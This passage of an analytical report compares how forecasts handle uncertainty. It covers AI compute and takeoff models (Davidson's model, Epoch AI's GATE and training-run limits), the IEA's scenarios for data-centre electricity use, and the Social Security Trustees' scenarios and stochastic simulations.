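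Tadepalli summarises the forecast as superintelligence in 2027, although the project defines superintelligence as a later milestone than TED-AI. The headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, likewise reports experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". This wording gives the early end of a range without its probability, so it would fit a forecaster who put the chance at 5 percent as well as one who put it at 65 percent.

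## Compute-based takeoff models and projections of compute growth

The AI Futures Model uses trends in AI benchmarks to estimate how much effective compute automation requires. An older family of models starts from the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain. Cotra spread probability over a wide range of answers and reserved some for the possibility that no amount would be enough. With steady trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, the median date for AGI was 2050. Tom Davidson built a takeoff model on this framework for Open Philanthropy in 2023, and Epoch AI used it in a model of the whole economy in 2025.

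Projections from two other publishers involve the same uncertain inputs but do not forecast AI itself. Epoch AI has estimated the largest training runs that power, chips and data will allow. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy, projects how much electricity data centres will use.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson defines takeoff as the time between two milestones. The first is AI that could readily perform 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value. The second is AGI, defined as AI that could perform all of these tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP and training AI that reaches the first milestone would take 10^32, or 10,000 times less.

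Between the milestones, spending on AI rises as its value becomes obvious, and AI takes over part of the research. Davidson guesses that automating 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up progress about 1.3-fold, and automating 40 percent about 1.8-fold. In the simulations, this automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than 5-fold a year during takeoff, and perhaps 100-fold. The milestones are four orders of magnitude of effective compute apart, so takeoff would last 5.7 years at the lower rate and 2 years at the higher one.

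Epoch AI built a website where readers can run Davidson's model. The default inputs are Davidson's best guesses, and readers can also choose a conservative or an aggressive scenario. Each scenario changes many inputs at once, so a reader can see how far the date moves but not which inputs caused the change or how likely the combination is. A Monte Carlo option, which correlates some of the inputs, produces a distribution of dates.

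Davidson also published personal probabilities for the length of takeoff, assuming AGI arrives by 2100, and called them "not robust". The first two probability columns in the table use a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP.

| Takeoff shorter than | From 20% of all cognitive tasks | From 20% of AI research tasks | From 20% of all cognitive tasks, if the median requirement were 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
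| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Cutting the requirement by a factor of 100,000 raises the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year by 15 percentage points, while measuring takeoff from 20 percent of AI research tasks lowers it by the same amount. The definition of takeoff therefore affects this probability as much as a 100,000-fold change in the model's most uncertain input, and a reader who compared two forecasts without checking their definitions could mistake one effect for the other.

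Davidson also argued that the inputs are linked. If the first milestone is hard to reach, developers will by then have used up the easy gains from buying a larger share of the world's chips, and hardware will be closer to its physical limits. Takeoff therefore tends to be slower when it starts later. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI required at least 10^38 FLOP. Sampling AGI's compute requirement and the growth rates independently would produce too many late, fast takeoffs.

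With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the model gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than those inputs assumed, and with newer data the model's medians fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The shift is roughly a decade, but the comparison is inexact because the 2040 date comes from a single run and the newer dates are medians. The shift came from growth rates, the part of the model that researchers can measure.

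### How well anyone knows past growth

Davidson had two estimates of algorithmic progress to work from in 2023, both for image recognition. Estimates for language models have since been higher.

| Estimate | Compute needed for the same result halves every | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, image recognition | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Epoch AI, image recognition | 10 months | 2.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, language models | 8 months | 2.8× |
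| Ho and colleagues, December 2025, many benchmarks combined | 4.6 months | 6× |

The rise from 1.7 to 6 is partly due to the rows measuring different things. Davidson suspected in 2023 that language models were improving faster than image recognition. The December 2025 study also used a new method that places models and benchmarks on a single ability scale, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. MIRI's figures for catch-up progress are higher still.

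All the language-model estimates rely on outsiders' guesses at training compute, because developers rarely publish it. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

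*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Twitter that this figure covers both the initial stage of training and reinforcement learning, a later stage. Vladimir Nesov, commenting there, pointed out that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more. The statement therefore corrects estimates for typical Claude models but does not show how fast the largest training runs are growing.

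If outsiders overestimate the growth in compute between two models, they underestimate the progress in algorithms. Suppose they believe that over two years compute grew 5-fold a year and algorithms improved 6-fold a year, which makes effective compute grow 30-fold a year. If they were right about the older model's compute but overestimated the newer model's by a factor of five, compute actually grew 2.2-fold a year. Effective compute still grew 30-fold a year, so algorithms improved 13-fold a year. If they had overestimated both models' compute by the same factor, both growth rates would have been correct.

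The errors in the two rates therefore tend to cancel, and a modeller who draws the rates independently will make the range for effective compute too wide. The split between the two rates still affects takeoff, because the feedback loop runs mainly through software. It also affects forecasts of a slowdown, because limits on power and chip production slow compute growth directly and so matter less if algorithms produced more of the past gains. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, but also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

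A rough calculation with Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP, measured in 2020 algorithms, shows how much the assumed rate of algorithmic progress changes the projected date. A training run of 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 is equivalent to 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms if algorithms have improved 3-fold a year since 2020, and to 5 × 10^30 FLOP if they have improved 6-fold a year. If compute keeps growing 5-fold a year and algorithms keep improving at the assumed rate, training runs reach the requirement in 6.1 years (early 2033) at the lower rate and in 3.6 years (mid-2030) at the higher one.

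The calculation ignores both AI's help with research and the expected slowdown in compute growth. It shows that an estimate of past progress affects the forecast twice, through how far AI has already come and how fast it will continue to improve. A higher estimate doesn't also raise Davidson's requirement, because that requirement is fixed in terms of 2020 algorithms.

### GATE and its uncertainty switch

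Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates the growth of compute rather than taking it as an input. One part turns investment in chips, factories and research into effective compute, and another turns effective compute into a share of tasks that AI can do. A third calculates economic output, some of which goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each point in time to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption.

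Users of GATE can change, among other things, the returns to research, the physical limits of hardware, the cost of expanding production quickly, the compute needed for full automation, and how easily AI can substitute for people. Epoch AI provides presets and plausible ranges for the inputs. With inputs set to their medians, GATE projects AGI in 2034, but the median date across many runs with randomly drawn inputs could differ.

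GATE also has an optional setting for uncertainty. When it is on, investors inside the model do not know how much compute automation will require, and they revise their beliefs as they see results. When it is off, the planner foresees everything. Epoch AI expects uncertainty about returns to discourage investment and produce a more moderate path. Because the setting represents investors' uncertainty rather than Epoch AI's own uncertainty about the inputs, switching it on gives neither an error band nor a probability that AGI will arrive by a given year.

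Another uncertainty in GATE is what happens to workers whose tasks AI takes over. The model uses two extreme cases, in which these workers either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. Epoch AI chose the extremes because anything in between would have made the model much more complicated. Running both cases shows how much the assumption matters, but not which is closer to the truth.

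A website of this kind helps users find out which inputs matter, since they can change one and hold the rest constant. But the effects of changing several inputs don't simply add up. If a user makes AI research more productive, the planner changes its investment too, so a second change to the cost of building factories has a different effect than it would have had alone. Some sources of uncertainty have no input to adjust. GATE omits the supply of training data and productivity growth that does not come from AI, and it reduces algorithmic progress to one number.

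### Limits on training runs

In August 2024, Epoch AI used probability distributions to estimate the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow in 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible.

| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 100 |
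| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 50 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,300 |

Readers can learn more from Epoch AI's ranges than from a preset. They can see that data is the most uncertain constraint by a wide margin, but that power is the most likely to bind because its range is the lowest. They can also compare the ranges with outside figures. The power range assumes that a distributed network could draw between 2 and 45 gigawatts. In the IEA's central projection, the total capacity of US data centres is about 100 gigawatts in 2030, so a single training run at the top of Epoch AI's range would need the equivalent of nearly half of it.

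The ranges describe what would be possible, but a developer might decide that a run of that size was not worth its cost. They also do not specify how the constraints are related, which affects the chance that all of them allow a run of a given size. Heavy investment would probably ease the shortages of power and chips together, but the supply of human-written text depends much less on money.

Anthropic's statement also affects estimates of how soon developers would reach these limits. A developer whose runs take 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and grow 5-fold a year would reach 6 × 10^28 at the end of 2030, well below the size Epoch AI thought feasible. An outsider who assumed the same growth rate but believed the 2026 runs were five times larger would project 3 × 10^29, which is above that size, and would wrongly expect the developer to reach the limits by then.

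### The IEA's four cases

The IEA decided that uncertainty about data centres required scenarios. Its April 2026 report, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, updates four cases that it first published in April 2025. It builds them from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. A server's average power draw depends on how much its owner uses it:

E = (P_max − P_idle) × u + P_idle

P_max is the server's maximum power draw, P_idle is its draw when idle, and u is the share of its capacity in use. The IEA adds storage and network equipment, then multiplies by power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data centre's total consumption to that of its computing equipment. It does this separately for hyperscale data centres (the cloud companies' very large sites), sites that rent out space or computing, and enterprise data centres, which companies run for themselves.

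The table gives the results in terawatt-hours (TWh). The world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025. The last column comes from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of the 2025 edition. Its Base Case figure is approximate because it is calculated from the statement that Lift-Off was about 45 percent higher.

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 | 2035 in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
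| Lift-Off | Stronger AI adoption, and bottlenecks ease | 1,008 | 1,637 | over 1,700 |
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply | 945 | 1,193 | about 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as Base, with larger efficiency gains | 868 | 1,013 | about 970 |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment, local constraints | 833 | 942 | about 700 |

The IEA gives no probability for any of its scenarios. It calls the Base Case its central projection, without saying whether that means a mode, a median or something else. It also says that shortages of equipment and chips are "reducing the likelihood" of the more aggressive near-term scenarios, but doesn't say by how much. It labels the 2035 figures exploratory.

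Treating the IEA's cases as a percentile range would mislead readers about both 2030 and 2035. In the 2026 report, the cases for 2030 run from 12 percent below the Base Case to 7 percent above it. The 2025 edition's Lift-Off case had data-centre consumption tripling between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh, which is far outside the new range. For 2035, the top case was about 2.4 times the bottom one in the 2025 edition and is 1.7 times the bottom one in the 2026 edition. The range narrowed even though the 2026 report says that growth after 2030 could be higher than expected and that there might be an even higher case. Without probabilities, nobody outside the IEA can tell whether it became more confident or only changed what the cases represent.

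Its data tables do let a reader work out what drives the spread. In 2035, the installed capacity of computing equipment is 1.8 times as high in Lift-Off as in Headwinds, and electricity consumption is 1.7 times as high. The second ratio is smaller because cooling and other overheads are slightly lower in Lift-Off. So nearly all of the spread comes from how many servers the world buys.

In every case, data centres draw an average of 48 to 50 percent of their installed capacity. This narrow range doesn't mean the IEA is sure of the figure. If data centres drew 53 percent of capacity in 2030 instead of 48, the Base Case would rise by about 98 TWh, which is more than the 63 TWh between it and the high case, Lift-Off.

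The IEA's description of its High Efficiency case attributes the savings to smaller and better AI models and perhaps more computing on users' own devices. It doesn't mention that, according to the tables, all the net savings come from enterprise data centres. In 2035 the case uses 180 TWh less than the Base Case. Enterprise data centres use 37 TWh instead of 234, while the other two types use slightly more than in the Base Case. Readers therefore can't use this case to estimate how much electricity more efficient AI models would save at the big cloud companies' sites.

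In the High Efficiency case, the IEA also treats efficiency and demand for AI as independent, keeping demand the same as in the Base Case. Elsewhere in the report, however, the IEA explains that efficiency gains make AI cheaper and so encourage people to use more of it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. If that effect is strong, high efficiency would come with high demand, and electricity use might fall little or even rise. None of the four cases combines high efficiency with either high or low adoption.

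Some of the inputs may also be out of date. For software progress, the report uses the 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The December 2025 study, published four months before the report, implies a halving time of a little under five months.

The IEA's starting point is also an estimate. Four large cloud companies reported using 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the world total, though the IEA had to derive one company's figure from its water use. The IEA had no reported data from them for 2025. It says that the 17 percent growth in 2025 was in line with its projections, but it estimated the 2025 total itself, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison with metered consumption would be.

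The IEA gives its full range of cases only for the world. Its regional tables cover only the Base Case, in which US consumption rises from 224 TWh in 2025 to 426 TWh in 2030. National grid planners therefore get a single projection from the IEA, even though it warns that some countries are much more exposed than others and that one cancelled project could change a region's outlook.

Epoch AI's range for the power available to one training run, from 2 to 45 gigawatts, spans a factor of more than 20. The IEA's four cases for total world capacity in 2030, from 200 to 241 gigawatts, span a factor of 1.2. The ranges differ partly because the world total is easier to forecast than one developer's share of it. But Epoch AI also meant its range to hold most of the plausible outcomes, while the IEA's cases describe a few ways the industry might develop and don't show how much of the plausible range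 lies outside them.

### What happened to the 945 TWh

The Base Case for 2030 has been reported much more widely than the other three cases. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), a Malaysian newspaper report on the first edition, said that consumption "will" more than double to 945 TWh. That sentence did not mention that this was one of four cases. The report also gave data centres' 3 percent share as a share of global energy, but the IEA meant electricity, which is only a fraction of the energy the world uses.

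*AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*, in the trade publication PV Tech, makes a different mistake with the same share, attributing the 3 percent to AI data centres alone. The IEA's figure covers all data centres, including those that run email and online shops. In the 2026 Base Case, AI-focused data centres use about 465 TWh in 2030, roughly half the total. The article mentions the upper case, but presents the 45 percent difference as a possible change to the 2030 share, when the IEA was comparing two cases for 2035.

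Expert readers can misread a central case too. The IEA's summary of the 2026 edition, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, rounds the Base Case for 2030 to 950 TWh, but the projection in the data table is still 945. In the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*, a former US State Department adviser who had reviewed the 2025 report took the rounded figure as a small upward revision and a sign that demand for AI remained strong.

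The Headwinds figure for 2035 rose by about a third, from around 700 TWh to 942, and consumption in that case no longer levels off after 2030. Yet the post said the only significant revision was the near-term cut to Lift-Off, and the IEA wrote that Headwinds was largely unchanged. For an electricity company deciding whether new power plants would pay for themselves if the AI boom faded, the change to Headwinds was the most important in the report.

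## The Social Security Trustees publish three scenarios and 5,000 simulations

The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension and disability system, have published both scenarios and a probability distribution in their annual reports since 2003, whereas the IEA gives no probabilities for its four cases. The trustees' actuaries adapted the simulation program from the scenario model, and it gives almost the same results when run with the scenarios' inputs. The scenarios and simulations therefore give different ranges mainly because the actuaries choose and combine the inputs differently.

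Social Security pays for benefits mostly with a payroll tax of 12.4 percent on earnings up to a yearly limit. The money goes into two trust funds, one for retired workers and survivors and the other for disabled workers. Total costs have exceeded total income since 2021, so the combined reserves are shrinking. One main measure of the program's finances is the depletion date, when a fund's reserves run out and it can pay only as much as it collects. The other is the actuarial balance, roughly the average gap between income and cost over the next 75 years. The Trustees express it as a percentage of taxable payroll, the total earnings subject to the tax.

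### Three sets of assumptions

The Trustees choose three values for each main input, including fertility, mortality, immigration, wage growth, interest rates and the rate at which workers become disabled. The intermediate values are their best estimates. The low-cost values are more favourable to the trust funds, and the high-cost values are less favourable. In each scenario, an input generally moves to a fixed long-run value and stays there for the rest of the 75-year projection. The Trustees attach no probability to the scenarios, although in their 2011 to 2013 reports they wrote that costs were "unlikely to fall outside the range" between the low-cost and high-cost results.

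The scenarios are far apart because they move all the inputs in the same direction at once. *A Stochastic Model of the Long-Range Financial Status of the OASDI Program* (Bye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) lists how far the balance in the 2023 report moves when only one input changes. The intermediate balance that year was −3.61 percent of payroll. The last row of the table combines the changes as independent errors, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

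| Input changed on its own | Gain from the low-cost value | Loss from the high-cost value |
|---|---|---|
| Real wage growth | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Mortality | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Fertility | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Immigration | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Disability incidence | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Real interest rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Inflation | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| All inputs changed together | 3.51 | 4.76 |
| The seven combined as if independent | 1.56 | 1.70 |

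If each low-cost value is equally far out in its own distribution, a combined gain of 1.56 points would be about as unusual as any one of those values. The low-cost scenario is more than twice that far from the centre, and the high-cost scenario is almost three times that far. The scenarios are extreme mainly because they combine values that are each fairly moderate.

### The simulations of 2003 and the change of 2021

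The Congressional Budget Office published its own simulations of the programme in *Uncertainty in Social Security's Long-Term Finances* (2001). The Social Security Administration began work on a model in August 2002 and finished the first version in February 2003. In a research note, the Social Security Administration (2003) cautioned that the spread of results depended on the approach and assumptions, and that nobody had settled which were best for policy analysis.

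The model runs 5,000 simulations and varies 55 quantities, 42 of which are rates of change in mortality for different ages and sexes. Each has an equation that the actuaries fit to historical data. In its simplest form, the equation is:

Y_t = M_t + φ × (Y_{t−1} − M_{t−1}) + ε_t

Y_t is the value of a variable, such as the fertility rate, in year t, and M_t is its mean for that year. The coefficient φ measures how much of last year's departure from the mean carries over, and ε_t is a random shock. Until 2021, M_t was the Trustees' intermediate value in every simulation. Fertility could therefore be low for some years, but its long-run average returned to the intermediate value. In the terms of the earlier compute growth example, the model included year-to-year variation but not uncertainty about the average rate.

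The 2021 change gave each simulation its own mean:

M_t = intermediate value + phase-in × (drawn mean − estimated mean)

The estimated mean is the historical average that the fitted equation implies. The drawn mean is a random value around that average, with a spread that reflects how precisely the data determine it. The phase-in rises from 0.1 in the first year to 1 in the tenth, which prevents a sudden jump from recent history. The simulation keeps the shifted mean for the rest of the 75 years, so fertility can now stay low permanently.

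The actuaries also tried drawing φ and the other coefficients at random, but many draws produced unstable series whose swings kept growing. For that reason, and because the mean mattered most, they varied only the mean.

Some results of the change appear in the equation for disabled men who recover and leave the programme, measured per thousand beneficiaries:

| 95 percent range | Rate in 2097 | Average rate over 75 years |
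|---|---|---|
| Without parameter uncertainty | 5.2 to 17.1 | 8.9 to 11.7 |
| With parameter uncertainty | 5.1 to 17.8 | 8.0 to 13.1 |
| Low-cost to high-cost scenarios | 7.6 to 11.7 | 8.0 to 11.8 |

The range for the 75-year average nearly doubled, but the range for a single year widened by only 7 percent because random shocks already made it wide. A modeller who checked only how well the simulations reproduced year-to-year fluctuations would have seen little wrong with the old version.

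For the programme as a whole, the effect was smaller. In the 2023 report, the figures were:

| Method | Central balance | Range of balances | Central depletion date | Range of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | −3.61 | −8.37 to −0.10 | 2034 | 2031 to 2067 |
| Simulations without parameter uncertainty | −3.72 | −6.39 to −1.68 | 2033 | 2031 to 2039 |
| Simulations with parameter uncertainty | −3.69 | −7.17 to −1.18 | 2033 | 2031 to 2040 |

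Each simulated range covers 95 percent of the runs. Adding parameter uncertainty widened the range of balances by 27 percent and raised the standard deviation from 1.20 to 1.51. The range of depletion dates grew by only a year, because the shifted means take ten years to reach their full effect and depletion was about ten years away.

The Social Security Trustees' *2021 OASDI Trustees Report* (2021), the first with the new method, gave a 95 percent range for depletion of 2031 to 2041. The Trustees noted that the simulated ranges were generally wider than the previous year's. They had also widened the gap between the low-cost and high-cost scenarios, mainly by changing the demographic assumptions. After the first ten years, the simulated range for yearly costs still fell between those two scenarios.

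The width also depends on the data. The equations use data from periods of about 25 years to more than 100. The Trustees warn that the true uncertainty may be larger, because history suggests there will be shifts that these periods do not fully contain. The Trustees also hold some inputs fixed, including retirement, marriage and divorce rates.

### Why the two ranges differ

In the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, the combined reserves run out between 2032 and 2039 in 95 percent of the simulations. The median depletion year is 2034, as in the intermediate scenario. The median balance is −4.38 percent of payroll, compared with −4.42 percent in the intermediate scenario.

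As in 2023, the simulated range of balances falls within the range of the scenarios. The simulations draw most inputs independently, which is a simplification. High fertility can therefore occur together with slow wage growth, and the effects partly cancel. The model links unemployment, inflation and interest rates, but a period of weak wages does not make low immigration more likely in the same run.

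The standard deviations in Bye and colleagues' study show how much correlation between inputs matters. When the actuaries vary one group of inputs and fix the others, the standard deviation of the balance is 0.84 for the economic inputs, 0.82 for fertility, 0.76 for mortality, 0.42 for disability incidence, 0.12 for immigration and 0.02 for disability recovery. If all of these moved together perfectly, the total standard deviation would be their sum, 2.98, almost twice the model's 1.51. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but the historical record of 75-year periods is too short to determine where. The AI Futures Model, in contrast, correlates the inputs for coding with those for research taste.

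For some individual inputs, such as fertility, the scenarios give a narrower range than the simulations. The high-cost value for fertility worsens the 2023 balance by 0.71 points, which is less than one standard deviation in the simulations that vary fertility alone. But the scenarios' range for the total is very wide. The low-cost scenario came within 0.10 points of a positive balance, which only 5 of the 5,000 simulations had.

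Averaging over time also narrows the simulated range. A simulation with very high costs in one year usually has more ordinary costs in others, so the chance that a simulation's average cost over 75 years is as high as the 97.5th percentile line is much smaller than 2.5 percent. In the high-cost scenario, costs stay high throughout, so the scenarios would generally give a wider range for the balance even if the two methods gave identical ranges for each year. The random means introduced in 2021 weaken this effect, because a simulation with an unfavourable mean keeps that mean throughout.

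Interest rates have a different effect on the trust fund ratio, which is the reserves at the start of a year divided by that year's cost. Once the reserves are gone, the Trustees continue the line below zero to show what the funds would have needed to borrow, although the law doesn't allow such borrowing. The low-cost scenario has high real interest rates, which raise the reserves slightly. The high-cost scenario has low ones, so its very large hypothetical debt grows more slowly. Both scenario lines therefore lie higher than they would if interest rates and costs were unrelated. In the simulations, interest rates are essentially independent of costs, and a run can have both high costs and high interest rates, so the simulated range does not fit between the scenario lines.

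Something similar happens when the Trustees measure the shortfall in dollars. In the 2023 report, the 75-year shortfall was $42.9 trillion in present value in the high-cost scenario, while the upper end of the simulations' 95 percent range was $60.9 trillion. The Trustees designed the high-cost scenario to be extreme as a percentage of payroll. It is much less extreme in dollars, probably because wages grow slowly in that scenario and payroll is therefore small. In an AI model, too, a "fast" scenario may give an early date for automation without giving an extreme value for electricity use or the length of takeoff.

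### Lines that no simulation follows

The Trustees plot the simulations as fan charts of yearly costs and trust fund ratios, with lines at the 2.5th, 10th, 50th, 90th and 97.5th percentiles. No line, including the median, represents a single simulation, because the simulation closest to the top line in 2050 may be near the middle in 2060.

Adding up values along a percentile line gives the wrong percentile for the total. Without parameter uncertainty, for example, the 97.5th percentile of the recovery rate for disabled men in 2097 is 17.1 per thousand. If the line stayed near that level for 75 years, its average would be about 17, but only 2.5 percent of simulations have an average above 11.7.

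A reader can take the depletion date from the chart, as Bye and colleagues do, by finding where a percentile line crosses zero. The method is approximate because reserves recover after running out in some of the simulations.

Each of the three scenarios is an actual path, because one set of inputs produces the whole line. The paths are unrealistically smooth because most inputs stop changing once they reach their long-run values. A planner can use the high-cost line to work out the consequences of 75 consecutive expensive years, but not to see how a recession followed by a recovery would affect the reserves.

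In 2021 the Trustees marked 95, 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent bands on their charts and called them confidence intervals. The Social Security Trustees' *2025 OASDI Trustees Report* (2025) keeps only the 95 and 80 percent bands and the median, and calls the bands ranges.

### A change in the centre

The actuaries designed the simulations so that their medians would be close to the intermediate scenario. Without random variation, every input would equal its intermediate value, and the drawn means come from a distribution centred on that same value. The Trustees report 2034 as both the median and the intermediate depletion year, but because of this design, the agreement is no evidence that the intermediate assumptions are right.

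Bye and colleagues note that, with this design, an unusual event such as the COVID-19 pandemic has less effect on the projections from one report to the next, apart from widening them. The drawback is that the model takes its centre from the Trustees' judgement and its spread from historical data. The spread reflects how precisely those data determine the historical average. If the Trustees were wrong to expect fertility to differ from that average, the simulations would not reflect the mistake.

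The intermediate balance fell from −3.82 in the 2025 report to −4.42 in the 2026 report, which provides a test of the simulated distribution. The 2025 median was −3.80. In the 2023 distribution, the 95 percent range extended about 3.5 points below the median and 2.5 above. With the same spread, the 2025 range would have run from about −7.3 to −1.3. The new balance is well inside that range, and roughly a third of the simulations would have been lower.

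The picture is less reassuring when one looks at the causes. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) breaks down the change:

| Cause | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|
| Lower fertility, mainly from a cut in the long-run rate from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman | −0.35 |
| Fewer temporary or unlawfully present immigrants | −0.21 |
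| The tax law of July 2025, which reduces income tax on benefits | −0.16 |
| Moving the 75-year period forward to include 2100 | −0.07 |
| New methods and programme data | −0.05 |
| Faster growth in productivity and earnings | +0.10 |
| Higher mortality | +0.09 |
| Other demographic changes and lower disability incidence | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.60 |

The tax law, the new period and the new methods account for 0.28 points, almost half of the net change. The simulations don't vary any of these. They are conditional projections, like an AI forecast that assumes no slowdown, so their range is too narrow to be a forecast of the programme's actual finances.

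The 2026 immigration revision had an effect of 0.21 points, almost twice the 0.12-point standard deviation from varying immigration alone in the 2023 simulations. If immigration's effect followed a bell curve, a change at least that large in the same direction would have a probability of about 4 percent. The scenarios covered the revision more comfortably, since the Trustees' deliberately chosen values allowed for a loss of 0.41 points. Immigration policy can change abruptly, and the 2023 study's history for temporary and unlawfully present immigrants begins only in 1999. Fertility's 0.35-point effect, by contrast, was less than half a standard deviation in the simulations.

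A single revision is weak evidence, but the balance has also fallen over a longer period. It improved slightly in the 2022 and 2024 reports but went from −3.54 in 2021 to −3.82 in 2025. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, the 2026 shortfall is 2.3 times the one projected in 2010, which implies a balance of about −1.9 then. If moving the 75-year period forward lowered the balance by 0.07 points every year, it would account for about 1.1 of the 2.5-point fall since 2010. The rest came from changes in law, methods and assumptions. If the central case were unbiased, the gains and losses from these changes would probably have come closer to cancelling over 16 years.

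The 2026 report still projects that the combined funds will run out in the third quarter of 2034, even though the 75-year shortfall grew by 16 percent. Fewer births over the next few years do not affect that date, because children born in those years would not be paying payroll tax by then. Someone who followed only the date would miss the larger shortfall.

### One date or two

The retirement and disability funds are legally separate. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) projects that the retirement fund will run out in the fourth quarter of 2032 and can then pay 78 percent of benefits, while the disability fund can pay in full until at least 2100. If Congress let the two funds combine, they would run out in the third quarter of 2034 and could then pay 83 percent. The Trustees note that forecasters often use the combined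 projection to describe the whole programme.

Some writers use the earlier date for when Social Security as a whole runs short, and others use the later one. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, calls Social Security "only six years from insolvency". The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, has a table with both dates, but where it discusses possible remedies, it describes the programme as becoming unable to pay full benefits "in eight years". Both organisations took their figures from the same report. Without new legislation, retired workers would face the cut in six years, so the eight-year figure depends on a change in the law that the briefing does not mention at that point.

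The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026) correctly reports that the date moved from early 2033 to late 2032. That is a change of one quarter, but the headline suggests a year. The article also warns that more than 70 million people could lose part of their retirement income, a number that includes 8.2 million who receive disability benefits from a separate fund that is not running out. The retirement fund has 62.3 million beneficiaries, some of whom are survivors of deceased workers.

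The simulations can add to the confusion because they cover only the combined funds, so the retirement fund's depletion date, which is the one in the headlines, has no simulated range. The 95 percent range for the combined funds begins in 2032. A reader could easily mistake the retirement fund's date for the pessimistic end of that range, when it is the central estimate for a different fund. The choice of fund moves the date by two years, the same as the gap between the median simulation and the early end of the range.

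None of these three accounts mentions the simulations or the low-cost and high-cost scenarios, and the Trustees' message to the public gives only their best estimates. Eleven years earlier, Meyerson (2015) observed in a Congressional Research Service paper, *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security*, that policymakers often focus on the intermediate scenario. The paper also reported the ranges. The Trustees' scenarios ran from depletion in 2028 to no depletion, while their simulations gave an 80 percent chance of depletion between 2030 and 2040. The Congressional Budget Office's 80 percent range was 2028 to 2037. The two 80 percent ranges overlapped heavily, but the Trustees' central date was 2033 and the Congressional Budget Office's was 2030.

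Central dates also change between reports. In slides about the 2023 report, the Social Security Administration (2023) noted that the projected depletion date had varied between 2029 and 2042 over the previous 30 annual reports. Including this range takes one sentence and helps readers who see only the latest date.

### Outside reviewers and the actuaries' replies

The Social Security Advisory Board appoints an expert panel every four years to examine the Trustees' methods. One panel, quoted in Biggs (2008), found simulated ranges much easier to interpret than scenarios, partly because the ranges have probabilities and can include correlations between inputs. The panel complained that the simulations looked like an addendum to the report, and recommended that they "augment if not supplant" the low-cost and high-cost scenarios.

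The 2019 panel went further and wanted the simulations' 95 percent range to replace both outer scenarios. *Findings from the 2019 Social Security Advisory Board*, a summary by panel member Gebhardtsbauer, explains that the panel wanted this because the low-cost scenario was far outside the simulations. The change would have removed an implausibly optimistic case. But the 2019 simulations did not yet include parameter uncertainty, so the Trustees would have replaced a range that was probably too wide with one that was too narrow.

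The panel's recommended assumptions and methods also raised the central estimate of the shortfall by 0.74 points. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *2019 Technical Panel Shows Social Security Could Be in Worse Shape* (2019) reported that this moved the projected depletion date two years earlier, to 2033. The panel still called the actuaries' projections "not unreasonable", because the difference was less than 5 percent of the programme's cost.

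The Trustees have kept both formats. They note that the scenarios give no probabilities, but say that neither approach is superior and that the ranges are "different and explainable". The explanation is in the appendix with the simulations, so a reader who stops at the highlights will not see it.

Kashin, King and Soneji (2015) compared the forecasts with actual outcomes in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*. They found that errors were approximately unbiased until 2000, but that most errors after that made the trust funds look healthier than they turned out to be. The researchers also treated the range between the low-cost and high-cost values as an uncertainty interval. Only one of the 29 intervals for male life expectancy at 65 in 2010 contained the true value. Forecasts of legal immigration did much better.

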